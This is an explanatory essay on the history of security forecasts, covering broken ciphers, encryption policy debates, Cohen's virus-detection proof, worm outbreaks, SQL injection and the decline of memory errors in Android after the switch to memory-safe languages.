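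Officially approved cryptographic schemes have been broken before. In 2003 a European project recommended SFLASH, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Four years later, researchers could forge SFLASH signatures in about a second. Bernstein cites an earlier estimate, based on the 15 entries in the contest that produced AES, that put the chance of a public break within a year at about one in three.

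These figures suggest that a new cipher, like a new defence for an AI model, is more likely to fail than its designers expect. The risk also declined with age. Of the post-quantum entries, 29 per cent fell in little more than the first year, and roughly 6 per cent of the survivors fell each year after that. AES, which researchers have attacked since 1998, has no known practical break. A claim that a cipher is safe therefore deserves more trust when many capable people have spent years trying to refute it, though SIKE shows that four years may not be enough.

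### The fear that police would go dark

American officials forecast the opposite, that encryption would protect people too well. In 1997 Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, told a Senate committee that the spread of unbreakable encryption would "devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism". The Clinton administration had already proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept a copy of every key. Few people wanted it, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the part that gave the government access. The government also restricted exports of strong encryption, but lifted most of the limits in 2000.

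The argument returned in 2014, when Apple and Google began to encrypt phones so that even the companies could not unlock them. James Comey, then the FBI's director, warned that the police were "going dark". In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple help unlock the phone of a dead terrorist in San Bernardino, California. The FBI dropped the case after an outside company found a way in.

The ciphers held up much as the officials had feared, but police found other ways to get the data. Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, had described the general pattern in 2002: "Cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated." By 2020 more than 2,000 American law enforcement agencies had bought tools for extracting data from phones, according to the research group Upturn. Companies handed over copies of messages that users had backed up to online accounts. In 2020 French police put malware on the handsets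 of EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, and read the messages on the phones themselves. European authorities later linked more than 6,500 arrests to the operation. The FBI secretly ran its own encrypted phone company, Anom.

The bureau's evidence for its forecast turned out to be weak. It had said that it failed to open nearly 7,800 phones in a single year, but admitted in 2018 that it had miscounted. *The Washington Post* reported that the true number was between 1,000 and 2,000.

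The officials were right that encryption would weaken wiretaps. American courts reported about 3,200 wiretaps in 2019. Investigators encountered encryption in more than 400 of them and could read the messages in only a few of those. A wiretap once worked on nearly any suspect with a telephone, while breaking into a handset takes time and money for each one, and investigators cannot unlock some phones at all. Encryption made surveillance harder but did not end it. Nor did it visibly devastate the fight against crime. The rate of violent crime in the United States roughly halved between 1993 and 2019, though this is weak evidence about encryption because so many other things affect crime.

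Governments also came to need encryption themselves. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers broke into the networks of American telephone companies, US officials advised people to use encrypted messaging.

### The weaknesses found with AI in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported two new attacks that the AI company's researchers had found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was evaluating. The other was a faster version of an earlier attack on AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. Neither affected any system in use. The model finished its work on HAWK in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

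The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone could check the HAWK result by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered keys. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green says that AI could hardly have become good at codebreaking at a better time, because the world was choosing new ciphers, except if AI undermines all the hard problems that public-key ciphers could be based on. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, took that possibility seriously in September, arguing that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions and that AI might break it.

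Two sets of findings followed, and news reports have sometimes treated them as one. Anthropic published the first set on 30 November. It concerns lattices, the mathematical structures behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by outside cryptographers, found that the new attack needs a large quantum computer and, against the current standards, vastly more computation than older attacks that were already infeasible. Even against the smallest versions of those standards, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

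The worry is about the future, because the attack shows that enlarging these ciphers in one particular way would add much less security than cryptographers had believed, and CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon. CIRG advised continuing the move to post-quantum ciphers, combining ciphers that rest on different mathematics, and building systems whose owners can replace a cipher quickly.

The second set is mostly secret. On 2 December three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects government secrets, asked industry to upgrade its encryption quickly. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that they also said recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased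 models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

The companies said these weaknesses had always existed, were unrelated to the lattice results and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They are withholding their methods. They also now plan to replace their own ciphers in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, which suggests they take the problem seriously even though they see no immediate danger to the public.

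*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Neither the companies nor the agencies have said which ciphers are affected, how much weaker they are than people believed, or what an attack would cost. The advice to adopt post-quantum standards suggests that older public-key ciphers such as RSA are affected, but this is an inference. Outsiders also don't know whether another government or laboratory has found the same weaknesses.

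Accounts of the government's response differ. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources saying Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused such research at the NSA's request. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them did, and the joint statement mentions no pause. Reuters' sources also say the NSA is considering security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, and a right to see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

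Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that, on present evidence, the mathematical basis of digital security is not crumbling. She wants researchers to disclose dangerous findings carefully, but doubts that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, so a pause may leave defenders ignorant of what their opponents know. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a financial interest in confidence in the field.

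The post-quantum contest supports her view that attacks are valuable, since nobody would have learned in time that SIKE was weak if researchers had held back. It gives less support to her view on timing, because SIKE was not yet a standard. The ciphers in question now protect working systems that will take years to replace, and anyone who finds a weakness before the replacement is complete can use it on both recorded and new messages. The case for briefly delaying publication is therefore stronger than the case for delaying research.

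None of the following predictions about encryption had a deadline. Poe predicted in 1841 that people could solve any cipher, which proved false; he did not address how often ciphers would be broken or how much harm would result. The 1977 prediction that nobody would ever recover the RSA-129 message failed in 1994, but there is no sign that such attacks became frequent or caused large losses. Diffie and Hellman predicted in 1977 that a machine could search every DES key. This was possible by 1998, though there is no public evidence of frequent attacks or great harm. Officials predicted between 1997 and 2014 that encryption would blind the police. It had not done so by December 2026, and public evidence does not show the harm they predicted, but they were partly right about frequency because police encountered wiretaps they could not read. Pimpale warned in September 2026 that AI might break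 public-key encryption, and it is still unknown whether this is possible, how often it would happen, or how much harm it would cause.

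## Computer viruses and worms: a proof that detection cannot be perfect

In the 1980s Fred Cohen, then a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, published a proof that no program can correctly identify every computer virus. Unlike Shannon's proof about the one-time pad, which favoured the defender, Cohen's seemed to favour the attacker. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, suggested the name "virus".

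Cohen also tested whether viruses worked. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) reports that he wrote one in eight hours in November 1983 and tried it five times on a shared computer, with the administrators' permission. Each time it gave him full control of the machine in under an hour, and once in under five minutes. The administrators then banned further security experiments.

The next year he tried a virus on a computer that enforced military secrecy rules. The virus moved from a lower security level to a higher one without breaking any of them, because the rules only stopped secrets from flowing to lower levels. Even a verified security kernel would have let this virus through if it enforced only those rules.

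### The contradiction

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, gave the proof, which resembles Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose that someone has built a perfect detector. It examines the code of any program and answers "virus" or "not a virus", and it is always right. Now imagine a program called Contrary, which contains a copy of the detector and does the following:

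1. It runs the detector on Contrary's own code.
2. If the answer is "virus", it infects nothing.
3. If the answer is "not a virus", it infects another program.

If the detector classifies Contrary as a virus, Contrary infects nothing, so it is not a virus and the classification is wrong. If the detector classifies Contrary as not a virus, Contrary infects another program, so the classification is also wrong. A perfect detector therefore cannot exist. Improving the detector doesn't get around this, because someone could build a new Contrary around the improved version.

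Watching what programs do, instead of reading their code, can't detect viruses perfectly either, because a virus uses the same services as ordinary software, such as those for changing files. Cohen pointed out that a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a working program, counts as a virus under his definition when it produces a new version of itself.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a detector that gives an answer for every possible program, never misses a virus and never raises a false alarm. A detector can avoid missing viruses by flagging every program, or avoid false alarms by flagging none. Useful detectors fall somewhere in between. Wrongly flagging Contrary does no harm because nobody needs that program, and the proof sets no limit on how well detectors can do with the programs that people actually run.

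Some false alarms cause serious disruption. In April 2010, an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to flag a vital part of Windows XP as a virus, and computers in many offices and hospitals stopped working properly. Companies that sell detectors therefore have to let some viruses through to avoid blocking too much legitimate software.

Cohen wrote that defenders might accept some misses and false alarms in order to catch many viruses. He also noted that defenders can build a detector for any particular virus, and attackers can write a virus that evades any particular detector. His example was a virus that marked infected files with the number 1234567. A detector could look for that number, and an attacker who knew this could change it to 123456. This contest explains more of the trouble antivirus companies have had than the proof does, because attackers rarely need anything as clever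 as Contrary.

Evans (2017) wrote in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list several related tasks that no program can do perfectly, such as detecting harmful behaviour that waits for a trigger, and discuss what defenders can still do. The same distinction applies to recent arguments that no filter can recognise every prompt injection.

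Defenders can also protect against viruses without detecting them. Cohen identified three conditions that together let a virus spread without limit: users share information, they can pass on what they receive, and their computers can run any information as a program. Defenders can limit the spread by removing or restricting any one of these conditions. Cohen concluded that complete isolation was the only policy that anyone could then prove safe, but that most people would find it unacceptable because they wanted to use one another's work. He thought limits on sharing were more practical, though he expected them to become stricter over time and make computers less useful.

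### The forecast of worms that spread in minutes

A worm copies itself from computer to computer over a network, often without anyone opening a file. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 web servers in a day. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, found that a simple equation from the study of epidemics fitted its growth:

rate of growth of a = K × a × (1 − a)

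Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines the worm has infected, and *K* is the number of new victims each infected machine finds per hour at the start. Growth is slow at first because few machines are searching, and slows again at the end because few victims remain. For Code Red, *K* was about 1.8, so going from 0.1 per cent of vulnerable machines to 90 per cent would take about five hours. A worm that found victims 20 times as fast would take 15 minutes.

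Staniford and colleagues described techniques that would make worms this fast, and predicted that one could infect most or all vulnerable machines in "a few minutes to perhaps an hour". They also thought that a slower, stealthier worm could take over more than 10 million computers. They warned that controlling even a million would let an attacker do enough damage to matter in a war. Bradner (2003) recalls some scepticism about the paper.

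The Slammer worm confirmed their prediction about speed less than six months after they presented it. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) measured the outbreak of 25 January 2003 in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and the worm reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It would have spread faster if its own traffic hadn't clogged the networks. Many network operators blocked that traffic within an hour, but by then nearly every vulnerable machine had the worm.

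Slammer infected at least 75,000 computers, disrupted cash machines and caused airlines to cancel flights. It had no code to destroy or steal anything, but did its damage by overloading networks and servers. Moore and colleagues, who included all three of the 2002 forecasters, concluded that people should now expect attackers to use fast worms as a standard tool, and that only automatic defences could react in time.

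### Why the mass worms faded

Fast worms did not become a standard tool. Two more large outbreaks followed, Blaster in August 2003 and Sasser in spring 2004, and then Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP. This free update turned on a firewall by default, which blocked unrequested connections from the internet, and encouraged users to install patches automatically. A worm can't infect a vulnerable program it can't reach, so defenders no longer had to respond faster than a worm could spread.

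The effect showed up in data from Microsoft's clean-up tool. Naraine (2005), in *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, reports that 79 per cent of Blaster removals were from computers running the original Windows XP and 21 per cent from those with Service Pack 1, with almost none from those with Service Pack 2. Seltzer (2006), in *The End of the Worm Era*, cites similar figures for malware in general: in March 2006, computers with Service Pack 2 accounted for 3 per cent of clean-ups, and those with older versions of XP for 63 per cent. Manufacturers had been installing Service Pack 2 on nearly all new computers for some time, so its low share can't be explained simply by few people having it.

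Microsoft had an interest in praising its own update, but its rival Symantec also thought the update, along with other measures, was probably responsible for a drop in the number of hijacked computers, according to CRN's *Symantec*. Cheap home routers also helped, because most of them block the same connections. Criminals also had less reason to write conspicuous worms once they could earn money from computers whose owners hadn't noticed anything wrong.

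Seltzer, a security journalist, concluded in August 2006 that "defense is advancing faster than the attack". He was right that most newer home computers had become much safer from network worms, but many computers lacked the new protection or did not receive patches.

### Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya

Three later worms spread among these computers. Microsoft had already patched the main Windows flaw that each one used, as it had with Slammer.

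| Worm | First outbreak | Patch released | Machines infected | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | January 2003 | 6 months before | at least 75,000 | clogged networks |
| Conficker | November 2008 | 4 weeks before | millions | sales of fake antivirus software |
| WannaCry | May 2017 | 2 months before | over 200,000 | disrupted hospitals and businesses |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | 3 months before | tens of thousands at one company alone | about $10 billion in losses |

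The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) cites an estimate that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. An informal group of companies and researchers blocked the web addresses through which Conficker's creators tried to control infected machines. When the creators increased the number of possible addresses from 250 a day to 50,000, the group recruited help from over 100 countries. The group largely succeeded, and the attack on the internet that many experts feared did not happen.

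The group failed to clean up the infected computers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million still infected six years later, and national clean-up centres had made no visible difference. A change to Windows worked better against one of the ways Conficker spread. Windows used to run programs automatically from memory sticks, and in February 2011 Microsoft sent older versions an update that stopped this. Infections by malware that relied on the feature fell by 62 to 82 per cent within months, depending on the version, according to Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%*.

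WannaCry, a ransomware worm, disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts, and hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). In March and April, officials had sent urgent warnings to install patches, but they had no formal way to check whether anyone had. Most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have patched them. The outbreak would have been worse if a researcher hadn't found and activated an off switch in the worm on the evening of the attack.

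NotPetya started with a Ukrainian company's accounting software and spread to businesses around the world. According to Columbia SIPA (2022), it used a hacking tool stolen from the NSA and another that steals passwords. The passwords let it reach patched machines as well. The shipping company Maersk alone lost up to $300 million, according to Fortune (2018), and the White House put total losses at about $10 billion. Britain and the United States blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

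This was close to the wartime use that Staniford and colleagues had feared, though it didn't require a million machines. Conficker infected far more computers but did much less damage, so the number of infections is a poor guide to harm. Cohen warned in the 1980s that a virus that spread worldwide before doing damage would probably stop most computer use for a significant time, but no virus or worm has done so.

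### The claim that antivirus was dead

In May 2014 Brian Dye, a senior vice-president at Symantec, told *The Wall Street Journal* that antivirus software "is dead" and estimated that it caught only about 45 per cent of attacks. The admission was surprising because Symantec was then one of the largest sellers of such software, but the company was also preparing to sell services for finding intruders who had already got in.

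Traditional antivirus software looks for signatures, patterns of code from known malware. Attackers can evade it by changing the code, as Cohen had described 30 years earlier. But the software still stopped a lot of ordinary malware. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Says Worm Infections Declining, but Web Attacks Rising*, computers without protection were 5.5 times as likely to be infected. This may be partly because people who install antivirus software are also more careful in other ways. Dye's figure could still be right for large companies, which face more attackers who test their malware against antivirus products before using it.

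Signature matching is still used, but alongside other defences. Newer products also use machine learning to judge unfamiliar files, check how common a file is on other customers' computers, and stop programs that behave suspiciously, such as those that rapidly encrypt many documents. Many companies record activity on every computer so that analysts can investigate an intrusion. Windows has included free antivirus software from Microsoft since 2012.

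These methods also make mistakes, as Cohen's proof implies. Software powerful enough to stop malware can also do damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, roughly 40 times as many as WannaCry was known to have infected.

Measured infection rates depend heavily on what counts as malware. Microsoft's *Antimalware Team Releases MSRT White Paper* reports that between January 2005 and March 2006 its clean-up tool found malware on one in 311 computers, or about three per thousand. CIO's *Malware infections tripled in late 2013, Microsoft finds* (2014) gives a rate of 5.8 per thousand for the third quarter of 2013 and about 17 for the fourth. The jump came from a single application that security companies had for some time classified as harmless. Microsoft has since ended the series of reports that gave these rates, so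 no directly comparable figure exists for 2026.

### Why phones have few viruses

Worms such as Cabir, which spread between Nokia phones over Bluetooth in 2004, appeared before phones had app stores. The iPhone and Android later restricted what apps could do. Each app runs in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which it normally cannot change other apps, so a virus in Cohen's sense cannot spread from one app to the next. Most people also install apps only from an official store, whose owner checks them and can remove bad ones later.

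The sandbox is a protection built into the phone's design, while the store's checks try to filter out harmful apps. Google reported that in 2018 about 0.08 per cent of Android phones that used only its store had a harmful app, compared with 0.68 per cent of those that also installed apps from elsewhere. These are Google's own figures, and they count only the harmful apps it recognised. Governments have still used spyware such as Pegasus to take over the phones of journalists and dissidents, but ordinary users rarely face such attacks.

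Phones therefore come close to the limited sharing that Cohen considered practical. He feared that imprecise limits would push computers towards isolation. That has not happened with phones, since billions of people find them useful, though users gave up some control over what they can install.

### Worms in software libraries

Programmers still share code much more freely. They build software from packages, which are components that other programmers publish in online registries. The largest registry, npm, has millions of packages, and one package often depends on dozens of others. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud infected more than 500 npm packages. It stole programmers' publishing credentials and used them to add itself to more packages. Firewalls offer little protection, because the victims download the infected code themselves.

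Trent (2026) argues in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that worms spreading through software packages went from novel to ordinary in 2026. Muncaster (2026) reports in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that the ChainDrop worm hit over 400 packages in August, with a combined two billion monthly installs. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, gives a package count three times as high. These figures don't show how many computers the worm infected. The install figure measures the packages' normal popularity, not downloads of the infected versions.

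Detection remains imperfect here too. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that in September a version of Shai-Hulud that researchers had already documented got past npm's malware scanning in four new releases. Antipov (2026), in *Атака, которая выглядит как обычная работа ИИ-агента* ("An attack that looks like an AI agent's ordinary work"), describes another npm worm, which could destroy files on programmers' computers. The title recalls Cohen's point about behaviour, since AI agents now install packages and change files all day, and a worm that does the same is harder to notice.

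Attackers also use AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* that, according to Amazon, generative AI is already changing what malicious packages look like. If attackers can easily rewrite their code for every release, signatures will become less useful. Defenders may get more help from one of Cohen's early observations, that a few users did most of the sharing on the systems he studied. He suggested that protecting those users would greatly slow a virus. The equivalent today would be to give the strongest protection to the accounts that publish the most widely used packages.

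None of these predictions had a deadline. Cohen proved in 1984 that no program can identify every virus without error, but he made no prediction about frequency or harm. The 2002 prediction that worms could take over most vulnerable machines within minutes or an hour was shown to be possible in 2003, but such fast worms stayed rare, and only part of the feared harm occurred, mainly from NotPetya. Seltzer claimed in 2006 that the worm era was ending. He was right about how often most home users would encounter worms, but wrong about whether major outbreaks were still possible and, as 2017 showed, about the harm they could do. Dye's 2014 claim that antivirus was dead was right in that attackers can evade it, but wrong about how often they do, because antivirus still stops much common malware. Its effect on total losses is unclear.

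## SQL injection and memory errors: two flaws with a known cure

Code Red, Slammer, Blaster, Conficker and WannaCry all got into computers through memory errors, a type of programming mistake. Another type, SQL injection, has let attackers copy or change the databases behind websites. Programmers have known for decades how to prevent both, so these flaws are a good test of how much designing out a flaw achieves in practice and how long it takes.

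### How a visitor's text becomes a command

SQL is the language in which most websites send commands to their databases. Suppose that a cookery site lets members look up their saved recipes. A member types the name Ann, and the site pastes it into a command:

`SELECT recipe FROM recipes WHERE owner = 'Ann'`

The database returns every recipe that belongs to Ann. The quotation marks show where the name starts and ends. Now a curious visitor types `Ann' OR 'a' = 'a` instead, and the command becomes:

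`SELECT recipe FROM recipes WHERE owner = 'Ann' OR 'a' = 'a'`

The visitor's first quotation mark ends the name early, so the database treats the rest of what the visitor typed as part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the database returns everybody's recipes. This does little harm on a recipe site, but Joel on Software's *What's a SQL Injection Bug?* (2006) shows how a visitor could use the same trick to add a second command that deletes a table of accounts.

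One defence is a filter that blocks suspicious characters such as quotation marks. It wrongly rejects a member called O'Brien, and it misses attacks that need no quotation mark. For example, if the site looks up recipes by number, a visitor can type `5 OR 1 = 1`. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), a warning from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, calls such techniques "brittle, difficult to enforce at scale" and often easy to bypass.

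A parameterised query keeps the command and the visitor's text apart. The site first sends the database a command with a blank in it:

`SELECT recipe FROM recipes WHERE owner = ?`

The database works out what this command does before it receives anything the visitor typed. The site then sends the visitor's text separately, and the database only compares it with the names in the table. If the text is `Ann' OR 'a' = 'a`, the database looks for a member with exactly that odd name and finds nobody. O'Brien has no trouble. This is a fix by design because the site never has to recognise an attack. (Prompt injection also turns data into instructions, but whether AI models can have a similar separation is a question for a later case.)

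A placeholder in a parameterized query can hold only a value, such as a name or a number. A programmer who lets visitors choose which column to sort by has to build that part of the command another way, and can still introduce an injection flaw there.

### The record since 1998

On Christmas Day 1998 the hacker magazine *Phrack* published *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* by rain.forest.puppy, the pseudonym of the security researcher Jeff Forristal. eWEEK's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009) describes it as probably the first public mention of SQL injection. Java's standard database tools had included the cure, parameterised queries, since 1997, partly because they saved time on repeated commands. MySQL, the database behind many small websites, added them in 2004. CISA and the FBI note that people have called SQL injection "unforgivable" since at least 2007.

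Criminals were also slow to take up the attack. Tom Cross, a research manager at IBM, told eWEEK in 2009 that they had learned to use it widely only in the previous year or so. They had plenty of targets. In 2006, Joel on Software cited a small survey that had found the flaw in 11.3 per cent of web applications.

In September 2007 Robert Graham, the head of Errata Security, warned that SQL injection was a great risk for websites built with many open-source tools or with older Microsoft technology. Nine months later, Seltzer (2008) called the warning prescient in *Microsoft Responds to the SQL Injection Problem*. Attackers had automated the search for vulnerable sites and compromised more than half a million, according to the Pwnie Awards, which are yearly prizes for hackers.

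In one of the worst cases, thieves also used SQL injection to break into the payment company Heartland and compromised more than 130 million card numbers, according to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. Their leader, Albert Gonzalez, had led the thefts from TJX. The breach cost Heartland about $140 million.

Every few years, OWASP, a non-profit, publishes a list of the most serious security risks in web applications. The Record's *OWASP Top 10 ranking has a new leader after ten years* (2021) gives the rankings up to 2021, and OWASP (2025) gives the latest.

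| Year of list | Place of injection flaws | Change in method |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 6th | |
| 2007 | 2nd | |
| 2010 | 1st | Ranks by risk instead of frequency alone |
| 2013 | 1st | |
| 2017 | 1st | |
| 2021 | 3rd | Counts cross-site scripting as injection |
| 2025 | 5th | |

The fall since 2017 is real progress, but the rankings are only a rough guide to SQL injection. A flaw can drop down the list because others have become more serious. The injection category also includes other attacks, such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run code in other visitors' browsers. OWASP now describes cross-site scripting as frequent but low-impact, and SQL injection as infrequent but high-impact.

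By contrast, MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranked SQL injection second, up from third the year before. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, starts from published vulnerabilities, so a flaw in a hobbyist's website add-on counts as much as one in a bank's software. OWASP measures the share of tested applications that have a given flaw at least once. Programmers evidently still make the mistake often, but mostly not in the applications that companies pay to have tested.

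A single SQL injection flaw can still do great harm. In May 2023 the ransomware gang Cl0p exploited one in MOVEit Transfer, a program that companies use to exchange sensitive files. According to SecurityWeek's *US Government Urges Software Makers to Eliminate SQL Injection Vulnerabilities*, this attack prompted the warning from CISA and the FBI. The attack affected thousands of organisations, according to the warning. The security company Emsisoft counted about 2,700, and found that the gang had obtained the data of more than 90 million people. Many victims, such as the BBC, had never used MOVEit themselves but had a payroll company that did. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with ransomware gangs, estimated that Cl0p would earn $75 million to $100 million.

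### Why the cure spread slowly

Each database command built by pasting in visitors' text is a separate flaw. A large program may contain thousands of database commands, and someone has to find and rewrite every unsafe one, so old code can stay vulnerable for years. Some of the websites Graham warned about in 2007 used older Microsoft technology. MOVEit first went on sale in 2002, before MySQL had parameterised queries, although its faulty code may have been newer.

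For years, the easiest way to build a database command was unsafe. Pasting text into the command takes one line, and it works as long as nobody attacks. This changed as programmers moved to frameworks, ready-made foundations for websites that build database commands safely unless the programmer overrides them. According to *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), by NVISO, a company that tests its clients' security, programmers now almost have to make an extra effort to introduce SQL injection.

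Changing a default setting can work much faster than giving advice. In 2007, malicious file execution, in which an attacker makes a website run a file of their choosing, ranked third on OWASP's list. By 2010 it was off the list. OWASP's *Top 10 2010-Release Notes* (2010) explains that the flaw had been common in websites written in PHP, which now came with a safer configuration. PHP's users didn't have to learn about the attack to benefit from this change, though the attack remained a serious problem in some other settings.

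Software makers also suffered little from selling flawed code. Healey and Jain quote a complaint from 2003 that there were "no real consequences" for selling bad software, and consider it just as true today. Customers suffered most of the damage, and few could inspect the code before they bought it. In 2024 CISA and the FBI could only urge executives to have their code reviewed and customers to ask whether it had been. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will let regulators fine makers who neglect security, but most of it is not due to apply until December 2027.

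### How memory errors work

Programmers wrote most operating systems and web browsers in C and C++, languages that let a program write to memory without checking whether the data fits. Suppose a program sets aside room for a name of 16 letters and someone sends 40. Unless the program checks the length, the other 24 letters overwrite whatever comes next in memory, an error called a buffer overflow. The overwritten memory may include the return address, which records where the program should continue after it has dealt with the name. An attacker can choose the extra letters to form a new address that points to instructions sent along with the name, and the computer then runs those instructions.

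Another common memory error is use-after-free. One part of a program frees a piece of memory it no longer needs but keeps the address. Another part stores new data there, and the first part later uses that data as if it were the old. An attacker who controls the new data may be able to take over the program. As with SQL injection, the machine then treats an outsider's data as instructions.

Anderson's panel described a buffer overflow in 1972, and the Morris worm used one in 1988 to spread across the early internet. In 1996 *Phrack* published a tutorial on the technique that a patient amateur could follow.

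### What stack guards and random addresses achieved

The first widely used protections left memory errors in place and tried to stop attackers from exploiting them. In 1998 Crispin Cowan and colleagues introduced StackGuard, which puts a secret number next to the return address. An ordinary overflow has to overwrite this number before it reaches the address, so the program checks the number before using the address and stops if it has changed. Cowan and colleagues wrote that StackGuard "virtually eliminates buffer overflow vulnerabilities".

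StackGuard stopped the attack in the *Phrack* tutorial, but two years later the same magazine explained how to get past it. An attacker could sometimes overwrite a pointer, a stored address that determines where the program writes next, and so change the return address without touching the secret number. StackGuard also did not protect against errors in other parts of memory.

A different protection marks the areas of memory that hold data so that the processor will not run anything stored there. A programmer known as Solar Designer released a version for Linux in 1997 and published a way around it the same year. The attacker changes the return address to point to useful code already in the program, instead of sending new instructions. In 2007 the computer scientist Hovav Shacham showed that attackers could string together short fragments of such code to make a program do almost anything.

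To do this, attackers have to know where the fragments are. Address randomisation therefore puts a program's code and data in different places each time the program starts. Shacham and colleagues tested this in 2004 on a web server running 32-bit Linux, where the code could be in only 65,536 places. They kept guessing and found the right place in 216 seconds on average. Modern 64-bit computers have far too many places for guessing to work, so attackers usually look for another flaw that reveals an address.

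Together these protections made attacks much more expensive. In 1996 a reader of *Phrack* could take over a program by following a free tutorial. In 2024 Crowdfense, a company that buys zero-days, offered $5 million to $7 million for a way to take over an iPhone. Few criminals can pay that much, but governments can. This is consistent with spyware being found mainly on the phones of journalists and dissidents.

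Computers whose owners were slow to install updates remained easy to attack. Most of WannaCry's victims ran Windows 7, which had some form of all three protections, but the worm's creators had a stolen tool that worked despite them. Google (2024) says that such protections made attacks harder but also burden every product that uses them, often at the expense of other goals. Automatic testing helps find memory errors, but people have still found others in heavily tested code. As late as 2025, Healey and Jain wrote that memory errors made up 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities Microsoft fixed.

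### Android's move to safer languages

A memory-safe language prevents the errors themselves. Java, for example, checks that every access falls within the space the program set aside, and reuses memory only when no part of the program can still reach it. The computer scientist Tony Hoare recalled in 1980 that his team's compiler was already checking that accesses stayed within bounds in the early 1960s. Customers unanimously refused the team's offer to let them switch the checks off to save time.

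The writers of operating systems made the opposite choice and stayed with C because they wanted speed and direct control of the hardware. Rust, a language sponsored by Mozilla that reached its first stable version in 2015, offers both. In Rust, each piece of memory has one owner at a time, and the compiler rejects any program that might use the memory after its owner has released it. Most of the checking therefore happens before the program runs. Programmers can relax some of the rules in sections marked "unsafe", which they need for tasks such as controlling hardware.

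Google's Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019 and has used Rust alongside Java and Kotlin since 2021. The figures below cover the serious vulnerabilities in Android's security bulletins.

| Year | Memory errors | Share of all vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2020 and 2021 | – | over 50% |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% |
| 2023 | slightly more than in 2022 | between 24% and 35% |
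| 2024 | 36 (projected in September) | 24% |
| 2025 | – | under 20% |

Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) gives the counts for 2019 and 2022. LWN's article of the same title gives the shares for those years and adds that 2022 was the first year in which memory errors were not the majority. Google's 2024 article covers 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025) gives the latest share.

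The number of memory errors in Android fell by 84 per cent between 2019 and 2024. This is better evidence than the fall in their share of all vulnerabilities, which happened partly because other flaws became more common. The figures imply about 70 other vulnerabilities in 2019 and about 160 in 2022. Memory errors were also the most dangerous kind of flaw. In 2022 they were only about a third of Android's vulnerabilities but 86 per cent of those rated critical, and they had made up 78 per cent of the Android flaws that attackers were known to have used in recent years.

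Google cautioned in 2022 that the link with safer languages was only a correlation. It had also improved its testing and added protections for C and C++ code. But it pointed out that other projects had adopted the same tools without a comparable change. More testing should also have raised the number of errors found, at least at first. Safer languages are therefore probably the main cause, though all these figures come from Google, which has publicly promoted Rust.

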